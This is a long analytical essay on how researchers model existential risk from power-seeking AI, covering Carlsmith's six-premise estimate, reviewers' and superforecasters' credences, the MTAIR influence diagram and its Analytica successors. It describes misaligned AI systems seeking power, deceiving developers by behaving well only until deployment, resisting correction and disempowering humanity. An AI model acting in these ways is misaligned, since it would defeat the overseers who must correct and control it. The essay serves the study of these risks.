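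Carlsmith doubts that warnings would be enough on their own. Developers might train a system to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems would also be better at avoiding detection, so warnings could become rarer as the danger grew. Even after every cautious person understood the problem, someone less cautious might carry on. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, but emissions have continued.

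The disempowerment premise covers what people do after a failure has caused enormous damage. Companies could recall products, and governments could pass laws, sign agreements or ban some kinds of automated system. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the US to use less nuclear power, and that people have refrained from human cloning mainly for ethical reasons. His 60% chance that such a failure doesn't lead to disempowerment therefore reflects a forecast of how companies and governments would respond, as well as limits on what the AI systems can do. Only the last premise, about how bad permanent disempowerment would be, involves no forecast of human behaviour.

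### Changing premise 4

The probability of high-impact failures is the obvious number to change to see how different conduct by labs and governments would affect the estimate. Reducing it from 65% to 35%, which reverses Carlsmith's odds, gives a total of 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.35 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 2.8%. Raising it to 100% gives about 7.9%.

Carlsmith gives a single probability that somebody deploys the systems, that the systems encounter situations in which they seek power, that the damage exceeds about $1 trillion, and that any response to earlier warnings fails to prevent it. Because this probability covers more than the decision to deploy, 7.9% is not the risk if developers always deploy, nor is 2.8% the risk if they are cautious.

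The 65% combines three probabilities, and the effect of making deployment certain depends on their values. Suppose deployment has a probability of 0.9, dangerous situations then arise with probability 0.8, and the damage passes the threshold with probability 0.9. These multiply to about 0.65, and making deployment certain raises the overall risk from 5.1% to 5.7%. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.95 and 0.98 also multiply to about 0.65, but making deployment certain then raises the overall risk to 7.4%. Carlsmith's report is consistent with either set of numbers.

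The probabilities of the later premises might change too. Suppose a strict international treaty makes high-impact failures less likely. Governments that can enforce such a treaty should also be better at containing a failure, which would reduce the probability of disempowerment. But the disempowerment premise applies only after a failure has happened. If a trillion-dollar failure occurred despite the treaty, enforcement had probably broken down, and the chance of containing the failure might be lower than Carlsmith's 60%.

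The total also leaves out some catastrophes. Carlsmith calls it a lower bound for existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, because such a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises are false. Somebody might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, a system that nobody wanted to deploy might be released by accident, or an AI that doesn't qualify as an APS system might seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He doesn't count catastrophes in which AI stays under control but gives too much power to the wrong people.

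A commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) thought the estimate was too low and suggested that splitting the argument into stages might be why. Carlsmith replied that almost any catastrophe of this kind would involve a high-impact failure followed by disempowerment. Catastrophes that the six premises missed would therefore mostly be ones where the incentives or alignment premise was false, and he didn't think these made up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, the total risk would be about 10%.

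### The reviewers' numbers

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to comment on the report and give their own credences. Twelve reviewers' credences are public, and the reviewers disagree on almost every premise.

| Reviewer | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Overall risk by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 0.5% |
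| Garfinkel | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 12% |
| Lifland | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Nanda | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 9% |
| Soares | – | 95%, given timelines only | – | – | >77% |
| Tarsney | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |
| Wallace | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | 2% |
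| Anonymous 1 (software engineer) | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 2% |
| Anonymous 2 (computer scientist) | 50% | – | >80% | well under 1% | <0.001% |
| Carlsmith | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 5% |

David Wallace and the anonymous software engineer both put the overall risk at 2%, but for such different reasons that the figure alone is of little use in deciding how hard to push for regulation. Wallace gives APS systems only a 10% chance of becoming feasible by 2070 and thinks high-impact failures are almost certain if the first three premises hold. The engineer gives APS systems a 90% chance but high-impact failures only 10%, partly because the engineer is optimistic that people would respond to warning shots. If high-impact failures were certain, Wallace's overall figure would barely change, while the engineer's would rise to about 23%.

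Nate Soares didn't give separate credences for incentives, high-impact failures or disempowerment. Instead, he put 95% on existential catastrophe given APS systems and difficult alignment, partly because he expected an incompetent response even if there were warning shots. Daniel Kokotajlo was also pessimistic about society's response. His six credences multiply to about 44%, well below his overall estimate of 65%, and he was one of several reviewers who worried that multiplying many premises gives misleadingly low totals.

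Neel Nanda thought Carlsmith explained deployment too much by rational weighing of costs and benefits and too little by bias. He also wanted warning shots to be a separate variable, so that readers could change the probability of an adequate response without also changing the probability that dangerous systems get deployed.

Eli Lifland argued that Carlsmith's framing of the premises makes people underestimate the problem of many actors. The premises encourage readers to ask how likely a particular system, or set of systems, is to disempower humanity. Lifland thought readers should ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which no developer will deploy a system that does so. That state is hard to reach if new developers keep appearing, which could justify very high probabilities for some premises, but people hesitate to give such probabilities because they sound overconfident. In the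 earlier example of 20 developers, a reader who pictures one typical developer sees a 95% chance of restraint, but the chance that all 20 show restraint is 36%.

In reply, Carlsmith said that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other factors, including misuse of aligned AI and disasters unrelated to AI. He agreed that reaching a state where nobody deploys such systems is important, and that the report could have emphasised it more. Lifland accepted that other risks were out of scope but still thought it important to work out which states would be stable enough to avoid a catastrophe. The published premises don't include a separate probability for reaching a stable state.

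### The superforecasters' numbers

Open Philanthropy later recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for a review by superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Ten of the 21 superforecasters were AI experts. They first made their forecasts separately, in September 2022.

| Superforecaster | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Overall risk by 2070 |
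|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 90% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.000009% |
| Expert 2 | 100% | 60% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Expert 3 | 60% | 70% | 30% | 70% | 7.7% |
| Expert 4 | 72% | 70% | 7% | 5% | 5% |
| Expert 5 | 30% | 40% | 80% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Expert 6 | 95% | 50% | 2% | 50% | 0.04% |
| Expert 7 | 95% | 80% | 20% | 33% | 0.8% |
| Expert 8 | 100% | 100% | 0.001% | 1% | 0.000002% |
| Expert 9 | 80% | 95% | 40% | 15% | 15% |
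| Expert 10 | 89% | 49% | 0.054% | 29% | 0.1% |
| Non-expert 1 | 95% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| Non-expert 2 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 40% | 0.1% |
| Non-expert 3 | 70% | 5% | 60% | 1% | <1% |
| Non-expert 4 | 70% | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Non-expert 5 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Non-expert 6 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 20% | 12% |
| Non-expert 7 | 90% | 40% | 35% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Non-expert 8 | 20% | – | 5% | <0.5% | well below 0.5% |
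| Non-expert 9 | 99% | 50% | 15% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Non-expert 10 | 82% | 10% | 3% | 0.5% | 20% or about 0% |
| Non-expert 11 | 85% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 0.3% |
| Median | 85% | 50% | 30% | 13.5% | 0.3% |

Their answers on high-impact failures run from 0.001% to 100%, and only two of the 21 went above Carlsmith's 65%. Expert 8 was certain that alignment would be difficult but thought there was almost no chance of a high-impact failure. A forecaster might give such a low number because they expect labs not to deploy dangerous systems, governments to respond to warnings, or the systems to do little damage, and the number alone doesn't show which.

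The superforecasters then discussed the questions with others on a shared platform and made final forecasts in May 2023. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), Carlsmith compared the medians of these forecasts with his own credences.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
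| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall risk | 5% | 1% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the first three premises gives about 21% for Carlsmith and 42% for the superforecasters, so they considered the conditions that lead up to deployment about twice as likely as he did. Including the fourth premise brings the two estimates closer, to a 14% chance of a trillion-dollar failure by 2070 for Carlsmith and 10% for the superforecasters. They differ much more on permanent disempowerment, which has a 5.4% chance by his numbers and 0.5% by theirs. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether humanity could recover from a very costly AI failure, rather than whether one will happen.

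The medians multiply to about 0.2%, below the superforecasters' overall estimate of 1%. The superforecasters also answered a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that didn't use the premises. They thought AGI was 40% likely by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, gave a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200.

Carlsmith lowered his confidence somewhat but didn't move far towards the forecasters' numbers. He hadn't found their written arguments very persuasive, and he was unsure how much weight their record should carry on questions about the distant future. He had also already accounted for the many thoughtful people who think the risk is lower than he does. He was least willing to defer on the last premise, which he considers largely a question of ethics.

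### International restraint as a game

Carlsmith's later *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats restraint as a choice that depends on what other players do. He asks readers to imagine two countries deciding whether to rush to build superintelligence. In his illustrative numbers, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the other country does, and 10% if neither rushes.

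If the other country is going to rush, you have good reason to rush too, because getting there first reduces the risk from 60% to 50% and gives you more influence over any future that follows. But if the other country is holding back, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, and the extra influence may not be worth it. Both countries racing and both holding back can therefore each be stable, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. Carlsmith warns that reality may be worse than either game, because some leaders may not believe in the danger and will rush regardless.

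Carlsmith remains fairly pessimistic about regulation, especially between countries, as he was when he gave high-impact failures a probability of 65%. But in a stag hunt, a country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If each government expects the other to race, both will race, so a forecast that coordination will fail can help make it fail. Carlsmith's 2021 calculation leaves out this effect because it treats the prospects for coordination as a fact to estimate.

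## The MTAIR influence diagram

Carlsmith's reviewers could replace any of his six probabilities, but the reasoning behind each one was written only in prose. The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, or MTAIR, tried to represent such reasoning in software. Its members wanted to map the disputed claims in arguments about AI catastrophe, show how the claims affect one another, and later add probabilities from experts. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led the project. The team presented a preliminary model in a series of posts, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, which began in 2021, and then in a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022).

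Both describe decision support as a possible use of the model. The team built it in Analytica, a program for drawing and calculating influence diagrams. Analytica has a node type for decisions, but the model the team describes has no decision nodes. It represents everything a lab or government might do as something to predict.

### Cottier and Shah's diagram

MTAIR grew out of a diagram in Cottier and Shah's *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019). The diagram has boxes for questions that divide AI safety researchers, such as whether AI capabilities will jump suddenly around the human level. Arrows lead from these questions to other questions, to failure scenarios and to approaches for making AI safe. One approach is to "use feedback loops to correct course as we go". Someone who expects a sudden jump has less reason to rely on this approach, because a jump leaves little time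 for trial and error.

These arrows run from beliefs to actions, so researchers can use them to see which work makes sense given their beliefs. The arrows don't show how much any action would reduce the risk.

Decisions by AI developers barely appear in the diagram. Cottier and Shah left out several premises that they considered important but uncontroversial among safety researchers, including that people will deploy AI where a failure could be catastrophic. Carlsmith's fourth premise covers much the same step, and his reviewers disagreed widely about it.

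A commenter pointed out that the diagram also omits whether AI developers will be careful by default. Shah had argued elsewhere that they probably will be, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. The commenter expected many people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a more pessimistic research group, to disagree, and added that an institution bears only part of the harm from an extinction it causes. Anyone relying on feedback loops needs a view on this question, because corrections help only if developers make them. The MTAIR team replied that this was a crux and that people were already working on larger models.

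### The modules

MTAIR's model concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The team defines HLMI as machines that, individually or together, can do or quickly learn to do almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans do.

The model consists of modules, each with its own nodes and arrows. The first few estimate when HLMI will arrive and what kind it will be. They combine forecasts of hardware costs and budgets with six routes to HLMI, including today's deep learning, simulated evolution and human brain emulation, plus a catch-all for other methods. A module of analogies and general arguments, many from human evolution, informs the estimates of how hard it is to improve intelligence near the human level.

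*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (Martin and Eth, 2021) describes the modules for what happens around and after the arrival of HLMI. These have four outputs: whether capabilities jump suddenly, whether AI speeds up AI research so much that progress becomes extremely fast, how fast the economy grows, and whether many comparable systems exist or only a few dominant ones. Other modules cover safety research and mesa-optimization, in which training produces a system that is itself an optimizer and may have goals other than those its developers trained it for.

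All of this leads to a node called Misaligned HLMI, which requires that somebody builds HLMI, that nobody finds a way to align it beforehand, and that people can't correct it as they go.

The final outputs are two kinds of failure. In Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI, a project gains a decisive strategic advantage, as in ASI-PATH, and uses it in a way that causes an existential catastrophe. A "project" includes the people who can direct the AI, so the failure may come from their aims instead of the machine's. Loss of Control covers catastrophes in which nobody gains such an advantage, and it has three forms:

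- AI systems pursue poor substitutes for what people want until civilisation goes irreversibly wrong.
- Many misaligned systems seek influence and together take power from humans.
- AI does what people ask, but competition between people destroys most of what they value.

The team stops at these points of no return and doesn't model the catastrophes that follow.

### What labs and governments do in the model

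Human behaviour appears throughout this structure. In the table, a hypothesis is a node that can have a probability, and an agenda is a research programme whose success changes the probabilities of other nodes.

| What people do | Node or module | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Companies or governments race to build HLMI | Race to HLMI | Hypothesis |
| A government runs a very large AI project | Budget for an HLMI project | Hypothesis |
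| Society accepts brain emulation | Legal and social barriers | Hypothesis |
| Labs keep major innovations secret | HLMI is Distributed | Hypothesis |
| Leading labs eliminate or absorb laggards | HLMI is Distributed | Hypothesis |
| Funders pay for safety research | Investment effect | Uncertain input to an agenda |
| People recognise that HLMI is near and speed up safety work | Extra time | Hypothesis within an agenda |
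| Researchers complete a safety method | Success of each agenda | Agenda acting on hypotheses |
| Developers fix misbehaving AI | Correct course as we go | Hypothesis |
| Governments, institutions or rivals restrain the leading project | Decisive Strategic Advantage | Hypothesis |
| The leading project directs an obedient AI to seize power | Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI | Hypothesis |
| People take themselves out of the loop and come to depend on AI | Loss of Control | Hypothesis |
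| People with obedient AI compete destructively | Loss of Control | Hypothesis |

The 2019 diagram presented correcting course as an approach that a reader could choose or reject, whereas MTAIR includes it as a hypothesis about whether correction will be possible.

Racing affects several parts of the model. If companies race, the budget for HLMI rises to match technology firms' research spending as a share of world GDP. If major governments race, a large state project becomes particularly likely, with a budget of about 1% of the richest country's GDP, in line with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. A race also speeds up improvements in algorithms. In the takeoff modules, it encourages secrecy and makes leading projects more likely to eliminate or absorb their rivals, so HLMI is more likely to end up in a few hands. None of these effects involves a lab cutting its testing short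 to stay ahead.

The MTAIR team discusses deployment in its reasoning about AIs that behave well only until they are deployed, where the developers' decision results from how the AI behaves beforehand. Deployment is not one of the three conditions for Misaligned HLMI.

The diagram combines restraint by governments with other constraints in a single node. The leading project can gain a decisive strategic advantage only if "governing systems" don't stop it, and these include state governments, institutions, laws, norms and even rival AI projects. A regulator who wanted to estimate the effect of a new law would first have to separate it from the effects of everything else in the node.

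### From a research grant to a catastrophe

The team's fullest example of a safety agenda is iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). In this method, a person works with AI assistants on problems too hard to solve alone, researchers train a new AI to imitate the person and assistants working together, and the cycle repeats with the better AI. A grant for IDA research would affect the risk of catastrophe through seven arrows in the diagram.

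1. **Investment effect → IDA research sufficient by year X.** More money brings forward the date when the research is good enough, though chance also plays a part.
2. **Sufficient research → useful results in time for HLMI.** The model compares that date with the date when HLMI arrives. "Extra time" allows for a burst of safety work if people recognise that HLMI is close.
3. **Results in time → IDA research successful.** Two further conditions must hold. IDA must be competitive, meaning affordable to train, efficient to run and able to reach any level of capability. It must also be "outer aligned", meaning that any system which does best on the training objective is at least trying to do what its overseer wants.
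4. **IDA research successful → Incorrigibility.** Success makes HLMI more likely to be corrigible, so that people can correct it.
5. **Incorrigibility → Correct course as we go.** Developers can deal with dangerous behaviour in a corrigible system as it arises. With an incorrigible one, they depend on noticing the behaviour and having time to stop it.
6. **Correct course as we go → Misaligned HLMI.** Correction prevents misalignment even if nobody aligned the system in advance.
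7. **Misaligned HLMI → Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI.** The leading project must also be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage and choose to pursue it.

The posts give no probabilities for this chain, so the ones here are invented to illustrate it. Suppose the grant raises the chance that IDA is ready in time from 30% to 50%. If IDA has a 50% chance of being competitive and a 60% chance of being outer aligned, its chance of success rises from 9% to 15%. Suppose also that HLMI is certain to arrive and is corrigible only if IDA succeeds. If developers have an 80% chance of correcting a corrigible system and a 20% chance of correcting an incorrigible one, the chance of successful correction rises from about 25% to 29%. If there is a 90% chance that nobody aligns HLMI beforehand, the chance of misalignment falls from 67% to 64%. With a 30% chance that the leading project gains and uses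 a decisive advantage, the risk of catastrophe falls from 20.1% to 19.2%.

A grant that makes a large difference to the research schedule therefore reduces the final risk by about one percentage point. If a race brings HLMI forward, so that the same grant raises the chance of being ready only from 0.1 to 0.2, the reduction is about half a point. The team suggested using the model for this sort of comparison, for example to see how the payoff from investing in an alignment strategy would change if hardware progress sped up.

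No arrow in this chain represents a lab's decision to adopt IDA. The competitiveness condition partly accounts for that decision, since labs are more likely to use a method that costs them little. But a careless lab might ignore a cheap method that works. The model also assumes that an uncompetitive method fails, but IDA could succeed despite being expensive if a government required every lab to use it, because no lab would lose ground to a rival by paying for it.

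The team was also unsure how much of the alignment problem IDA would solve. IDA addresses the training objective, but a system trained on a good objective may still learn different goals, which is why mesa-optimization has its own arrow into Incorrigibility. My invented assumption that success guarantees a corrigible system therefore favors the grant.

### Decision support without decision nodes

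The team's guide to reading the diagrams lists variable nodes, modules and small squares. The squares are AND, OR and NOT gates, whereas influence diagrams traditionally use rectangles for decisions.

Some of the missing decision nodes wouldn't be hard to add. A philanthropic funder could replace the uncertain "investment effect" with a choice of budgets, then compare the risk under each. The funder would also need a value for each outcome and an estimate of what the money could achieve elsewhere. Modeling a government's decision whether to join a race would take a larger change, because racing affects budgets, algorithms, secrecy and what happens to rivals, and other governments will respond.

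The MTAIR team asked safety researchers for the kind of numbers a funder needs. Its template described an imaginary agenda with a 5% chance of a workable procedure within five years and a 10% chance within 20, rising to 20% and 30% with additional resources. One researcher responded with a description of his work on the safety of brain-like AI, including his assumptions about the path to HLMI, but gave no probabilities of success.

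Many of the model's arrows don't represent causes, so adding decision nodes would not be enough to make it reliable for policy. An arrow from one node to another means only that information about the first changes the estimate of the second. Martin and Eth draw an arrow from the date of HLMI to the number of breakthroughs still needed to reach it, and warn that the logic may feel backwards. If HLMI is a long way off, researchers probably have many discoveries left to make. Each discovery is then a smaller step, which makes a sudden jump in capabilities less likely.

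Suppose a treaty delays HLMI by 20 years. If a user enters the later date and lets the model update, the probability of a sudden jump falls, because the later date raises the model's estimate of how many breakthroughs remain. But a treaty doesn't change how many breakthroughs HLMI requires. The delay may be valuable for other reasons, such as the extra time for IDA research, but the lower probability of a sudden jump is not a real benefit of the treaty. Treating a lab's decision to pause and a pause imposed on it as the same event is the same mistake. To avoid it, someone would have to decide which of the model's arrows to cut for each policy.

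### The plan to consult experts

The team planned to fill in the map with probabilities from experts. Users would be able to rely on a few chosen experts, take a weighted average of many, or enter their own probabilities. Analytica would then run a Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing random values for the inputs to estimate the probability of each outcome.

A member of the team said they didn't build a large Bayesian network partly because experts would have had to supply so many probabilities. A single yes-or-no node with six yes-or-no inputs requires 64 separate probabilities. Analytica allows more flexibility in how nodes combine, but its algorithms can't do much of what people use Bayesian networks for.

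Before asking experts for numbers, the team wanted to know whether they meant the same things by the same words. It adapted pile sorting, a method from anthropology. Participants sort cards with AI safety terms into groups that make sense to them and explain their choices as they go. They can add missing terms or put a copy of a card in more than one group. An interviewer asks why certain cards belong together and whether other people would agree. The team hoped to compare the results to find where experts' basic understanding of the subject differs.

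Pile sorting suits a field in which people dispute the concepts as well as the probabilities. An expert who thinks "HLMI" is a confused idea can't usefully say when it will arrive. But the method produces conversations and arrangements of cards, and when the team described it, they hadn't worked out how to summarise these, let alone turn them into numbers. They had tested the method only on their own members.

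Englander told a reader of the posts that the team had not yet done much of the quantitative work or the formal elicitation. It had built a dashboard where users could enter their own numbers and see updated results, but the posts focused on the qualitative map. The 2022 report describes an initial software version that can take probability estimates. Neither the posts nor the report's summary gives a probability of catastrophe. Members of the project later quantified Carlsmith's much smaller argument instead. A 2025 thesis cites MTAIR's limitations as a reason to automate the work (chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations*).

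### What critics and the team thought was missing

The model's size made it hard for outsiders to examine. One admirer thought the posts' length and density had kept them from getting the attention they deserved, and he suggested an interactive website. Englander replied that the full graph already let users expand and collapse its parts, but that Analytica's web version was too clumsy to use. Editing the full model required an expensive licence. Another reader could not find a legible image of the whole graph in the posts or the report.

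Readers also questioned how the team had divided up the subject. One proposed a route to HLMI in which engineers train a neural network to imitate recordings of brain activity, which didn't fit neatly under either deep learning or brain emulation. The team replied that it could go under "other methods", but that the model didn't handle approaches between its categories well. The same difficulty would arise for a policy that falls between two nodes, such as a government taking partial control of a private lab. The team expected and invited disagreement over structure. Its introduction has a section headed "The Model is (Already) Wrong", and the team treated readers' comments as a first form of expert consultation.

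The model leaves out several of the biggest governance questions. The original plan had green nodes for both technical and governance agendas, but the team went on to describe only technical ones. The team says that the model doesn't capture the possibility that humanity avoids Misaligned HLMI by agreeing never to build it. According to notes accompanying *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, regulation and slow political processes could hold back economic growth after HLMI, and this part of the model needs much more detail. The team also admits that its treatment of Loss of Control ignores the chance that people regain control after temporarily losing it.

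The model has no loops, so it is hard to represent actors who respond to each other. The team acknowledges this for economic feedback, such as when early AI raises GDP and so increases the money available for more AI. The problem is at least as serious for a race, in which each government speeds up because the other has. A modeler could avoid the loop by giving each government a separate node for each year, so that one country's spending in 2028 depends on the other's in 2027. Two countries over ten years would need 20 nodes for spending alone, and experts would have to estimate how each government reacts at every step.

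## Carlsmith's argument as software: the 2023 Analytica model and the 2025 AMTAIR network

In *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, Martin, Chrisman and Englander (2023) turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive Analytica model that anyone can run in a web browser. The model is part of the MTAIR project. It covers much less than the project's earlier map, but it does produce a number. The user sets a slider for each of Carlsmith's six premises, and the model multiplies the values.

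The user can also load the credences of the reviewers Open Philanthropy consulted, give some reviewers more weight than others, and blend the result with "outside view" considerations, which judge a prediction by its resemblance to other predictions instead of by its steps. One such consideration is that people who forecast disasters may suffer from "sleepwalk bias", a tendency to underestimate how hard others will work to prevent a disaster they can see coming. Martin and colleagues point out that even the Cold War rivals avoided nuclear war. But a user who lowers the risk on these grounds could count people's responses to warnings twice, because Carlsmith's credences for high-impact failures and disempowerment already allow for them.

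### Deployment without a slider

Martin and colleagues' summary of the argument includes a claim that Carlsmith doesn't list separately. After the premise about alignment difficulty, they state that misaligned APS systems "will in fact be built and deployed" despite the difficulty. The next claim in their summary is that these systems will be capable of causing a large global catastrophe upon deployment. Carlsmith covers the deployment, the damage and any failure to respond to earlier warnings in one premise.

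The new wording assumes that the difficulty of making safe systems won't stop everyone from deploying unsafe ones. It doesn't specify what the deployers know. The claim would be true if a system fooled its developers, if a lab knowingly accepted a 10% risk, or if a lab's leaders didn't care. Better tests might stop the lab that was fooled but not the one with indifferent leaders. One deployer is enough to make the claim true, even if 19 of 20 developers hold back.

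The summary has seven claims, including the one about deployment, but the model has only six sliders. Suppose a user gives deployment a 70% chance and thinks that a deployed misaligned system has a 93% chance of causing a high-impact failure. Carlsmith's premise covers both probabilities, so the user would enter 65%, and his other figures would then give a total risk of 5.1%. A user who answers the reworded claim instead will enter 93%, have no slider for the 70%, and get a total risk of 7.4%.

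One of the modelers later held a workshop on the model with research fellows, who had trouble with the same steps. They noted that safe APS systems could exist even if alignment was hard, for example if conscientious labs led the field and reckless competitors followed. A user estimating the probability of high-impact failures therefore has to average over very different worlds, including some where aligned systems already defend against misaligned ones, some where warning shots have produced a strong response, and some where a system improves too fast for anyone to react. Several fellows wanted to split the alignment premise into the chance that somebody builds misaligned systems and the difficulty of building aligned ones. They also said the model didn't make clear that developers' ability to detect misalignment would affect deployment.

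### Pooling the reviewers

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives 9.15% as the median risk among Carlsmith's reviewers. The median of the reviewers' own overall estimates is much lower, between 2% and 3.5%. The 9.15% probably comes from multiplying the median answers to each premise, a combination that may not match any one reviewer's views. Multiplying the reviewers' median answers on the four middle premises by Carlsmith's own figures for the first and last gives about 9.2%.

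The model represents the reviewers' disagreement by fitting a logit-normal distribution to their answers on each premise. The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1−p)), which can be any number, so a bell curve fitted to the logits never produces a probability below 0 or above 1. The model centres each curve on the median answer and gives it the same variance as the reviewers' logits. It then simulates many experts, each time drawing a probability for each of the six premises and multiplying the six together. The product is below 1% for half of the simulated experts and above 27% for about one in 20.

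Among the real reviewers, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Soares all gave estimates above 27%. Soares didn't give a credence for every premise, but even without him the share is two in 11. That share could be due to chance in such a small group. Another likely reason is that the simulation draws each premise separately, so a pessimistic answer on one premise often comes with an optimistic answer on another, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland were pessimistic on nearly everything.

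With Carlsmith's own credences and no uncertainty about them, the simulation gives a risk of 5%. As the modelers widen the distributions, the median falls to about 0.75% and keeps falling. A forum writer using the name Froolow had taken a similar drop to mean that the risk was lower than Carlsmith thought, but the mean in the simulation hardly changes.

An example with two premises shows why. If each has a probability of exactly 0.5, their product is 0.25. If each probability is instead equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, independently of the other, the product is 0.04 a quarter of the time, 0.16 half of the time and 0.64 a quarter of the time. The median falls to 0.16, but the mean is still 0.25 because the 0.64 offsets the lower values. A government comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm needs the mean, so being less sure about the premises does not weaken the case for the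 precaution.

### One cause behind two premises

The mean stays put only if the premises are independent. For any two uncertain quantities x and y, the mean of the product is

E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y),

where the covariance is positive if x and y tend to be high together. Martin and colleagues accept that the covariances between Carlsmith's premises are probably not zero, but their model treats them all as zero.

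Human choices are an obvious source of covariance, as with the reckless lab whose containment and goal safety both failed. Suppose one premise is that labs deploy a misaligned system and the other is that they fail to shut it down in time. Each premise has a probability of 0.2 if labs are cautious and 0.8 if they are reckless. If both cases are equally likely, the product of the two probabilities is either 0.04 or 0.64, with a mean of 0.34. Multiplying the premises' average probabilities, which are both 0.5, gives only 0.25.

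Carlsmith's conditional credences can allow for this. Labs that have deployed a misaligned system are probably the reckless kind, so the second premise should have a credence of 0.68, which makes the product 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34. But a user who moves one slider at a time can easily forget this adjustment, and a simulation that draws each premise separately can't make it.

The mistake also affects estimates of what a policy would achieve. A law that made all labs cautious would cut the risk from 0.34 to 0.04. An analyst who assumes independence and thinks the law affects only deployment would lower the probability of the first premise to 0.2, leave the second at 0.5, and report a fall from 0.25 to 0.10, which is half the true reduction.

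Covariance can also be negative. If a frightening technology makes deployment accidents more likely but also makes governments more willing to act, one premise should have a probability of 0.8 whenever the other should have 0.2. Their product is then always 0.16, and assuming independence overstates the risk.

### Does catastrophe or survival need many things to go right?

Carlsmith describes a catastrophe that happens only if six claims are all true. Others think survival is the outcome that has many requirements. If every claim has a single probability, an analyst can restate one version as the other without changing the answer. If the probabilities are uncertain, the first version tends to lower the median risk and the second tends to raise it. For example, if survival required two things, and the probability of each was equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, the median chance of survival would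 be 0.16. The median risk would then be 0.84, although the mean risk would be 0.75.

Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AI above 90% within our lifetimes. He thinks that most possible futures end in ruin and that only a narrow path avoids it. Much of his list of requirements concerns what organisations do:

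- Either one organisation is alone in being able to build AGI for several years, or all the capable ones are cautious and avoid putting pressure on each other.
- No government blunders in a way that stops a responsible group from using AGI to protect the world.
- The first teams to get AGI care about alignment in the right way, and don't split up or leak the technology.
- Their managers can tell real alignment solutions from fake ones, even under great pressure.

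Soares admits that these requirements are correlated, mainly through humanity's general competence. A world that meets one is more likely to meet the rest, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. He finds little comfort in this, because he thinks the response to COVID-19 showed how low that competence is.

Alex Lintz developed a related model after talking to Soares. His *Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe* (2022) groups the requirements into technical alignment, safety-conscious deployment decisions, and coordination between the organisations that could deploy AGI. The deployment pillar fails if even one of those organisations would release an unsafe system, through ignorance or indifference. The coordination pillar depends on the pressure the organisations are under. In one of his scenarios, the leading labs form a careful coalition with a large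 lead, the US government breaks it up under antitrust law, and one former member deploys too early because it fears the others will.

Lintz lets success on one pillar make up for weakness on another. In his illustration, survival takes 100 points, which could be split 33, 33 and 34, or 90, 5 and 5. This is less demanding than requiring every pillar to succeed. If each pillar independently earned either 20 or 50 points with equal probability, the total would reach 100 half of the time, but all three pillars would earn 50 only one time in eight. Lintz also expects the pillars to be correlated, and warns against multiplying three 10% chances together. For example, a tool that could read an AI's intentions would be technical progress and would also make good deployment decisions much easier.

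Lintz explicitly assumes that deploying an unaligned AGI almost certainly kills everyone. Anyone who accepts this has to put all the useful human choices before deployment. A commenter on Soares's post objected that Soares relied on much the same claim without listing it as a premise. Carlsmith, by contrast, gives people a 60% chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment even after a failure that causes a trillion dollars in damage.

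Martin and colleagues describe an objection to this framing of survival. Humanity has never dealt with a threat by first securing a clear path to a stable outcome, so a model that requires one rules out "muddling through", where people survive without a plan by fixing problems as they appear. Many experts consider that realistic. Soares's side can answer that AI is different because many actors are working on it and any one of them could cause a catastrophe. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how fast AI improves and on whether a first mistake leaves anyone able to correct it. Martin and colleagues think modelers should remain uncertain about the framing, and suggest running a version of Lintz's model alongside Carlsmith's.

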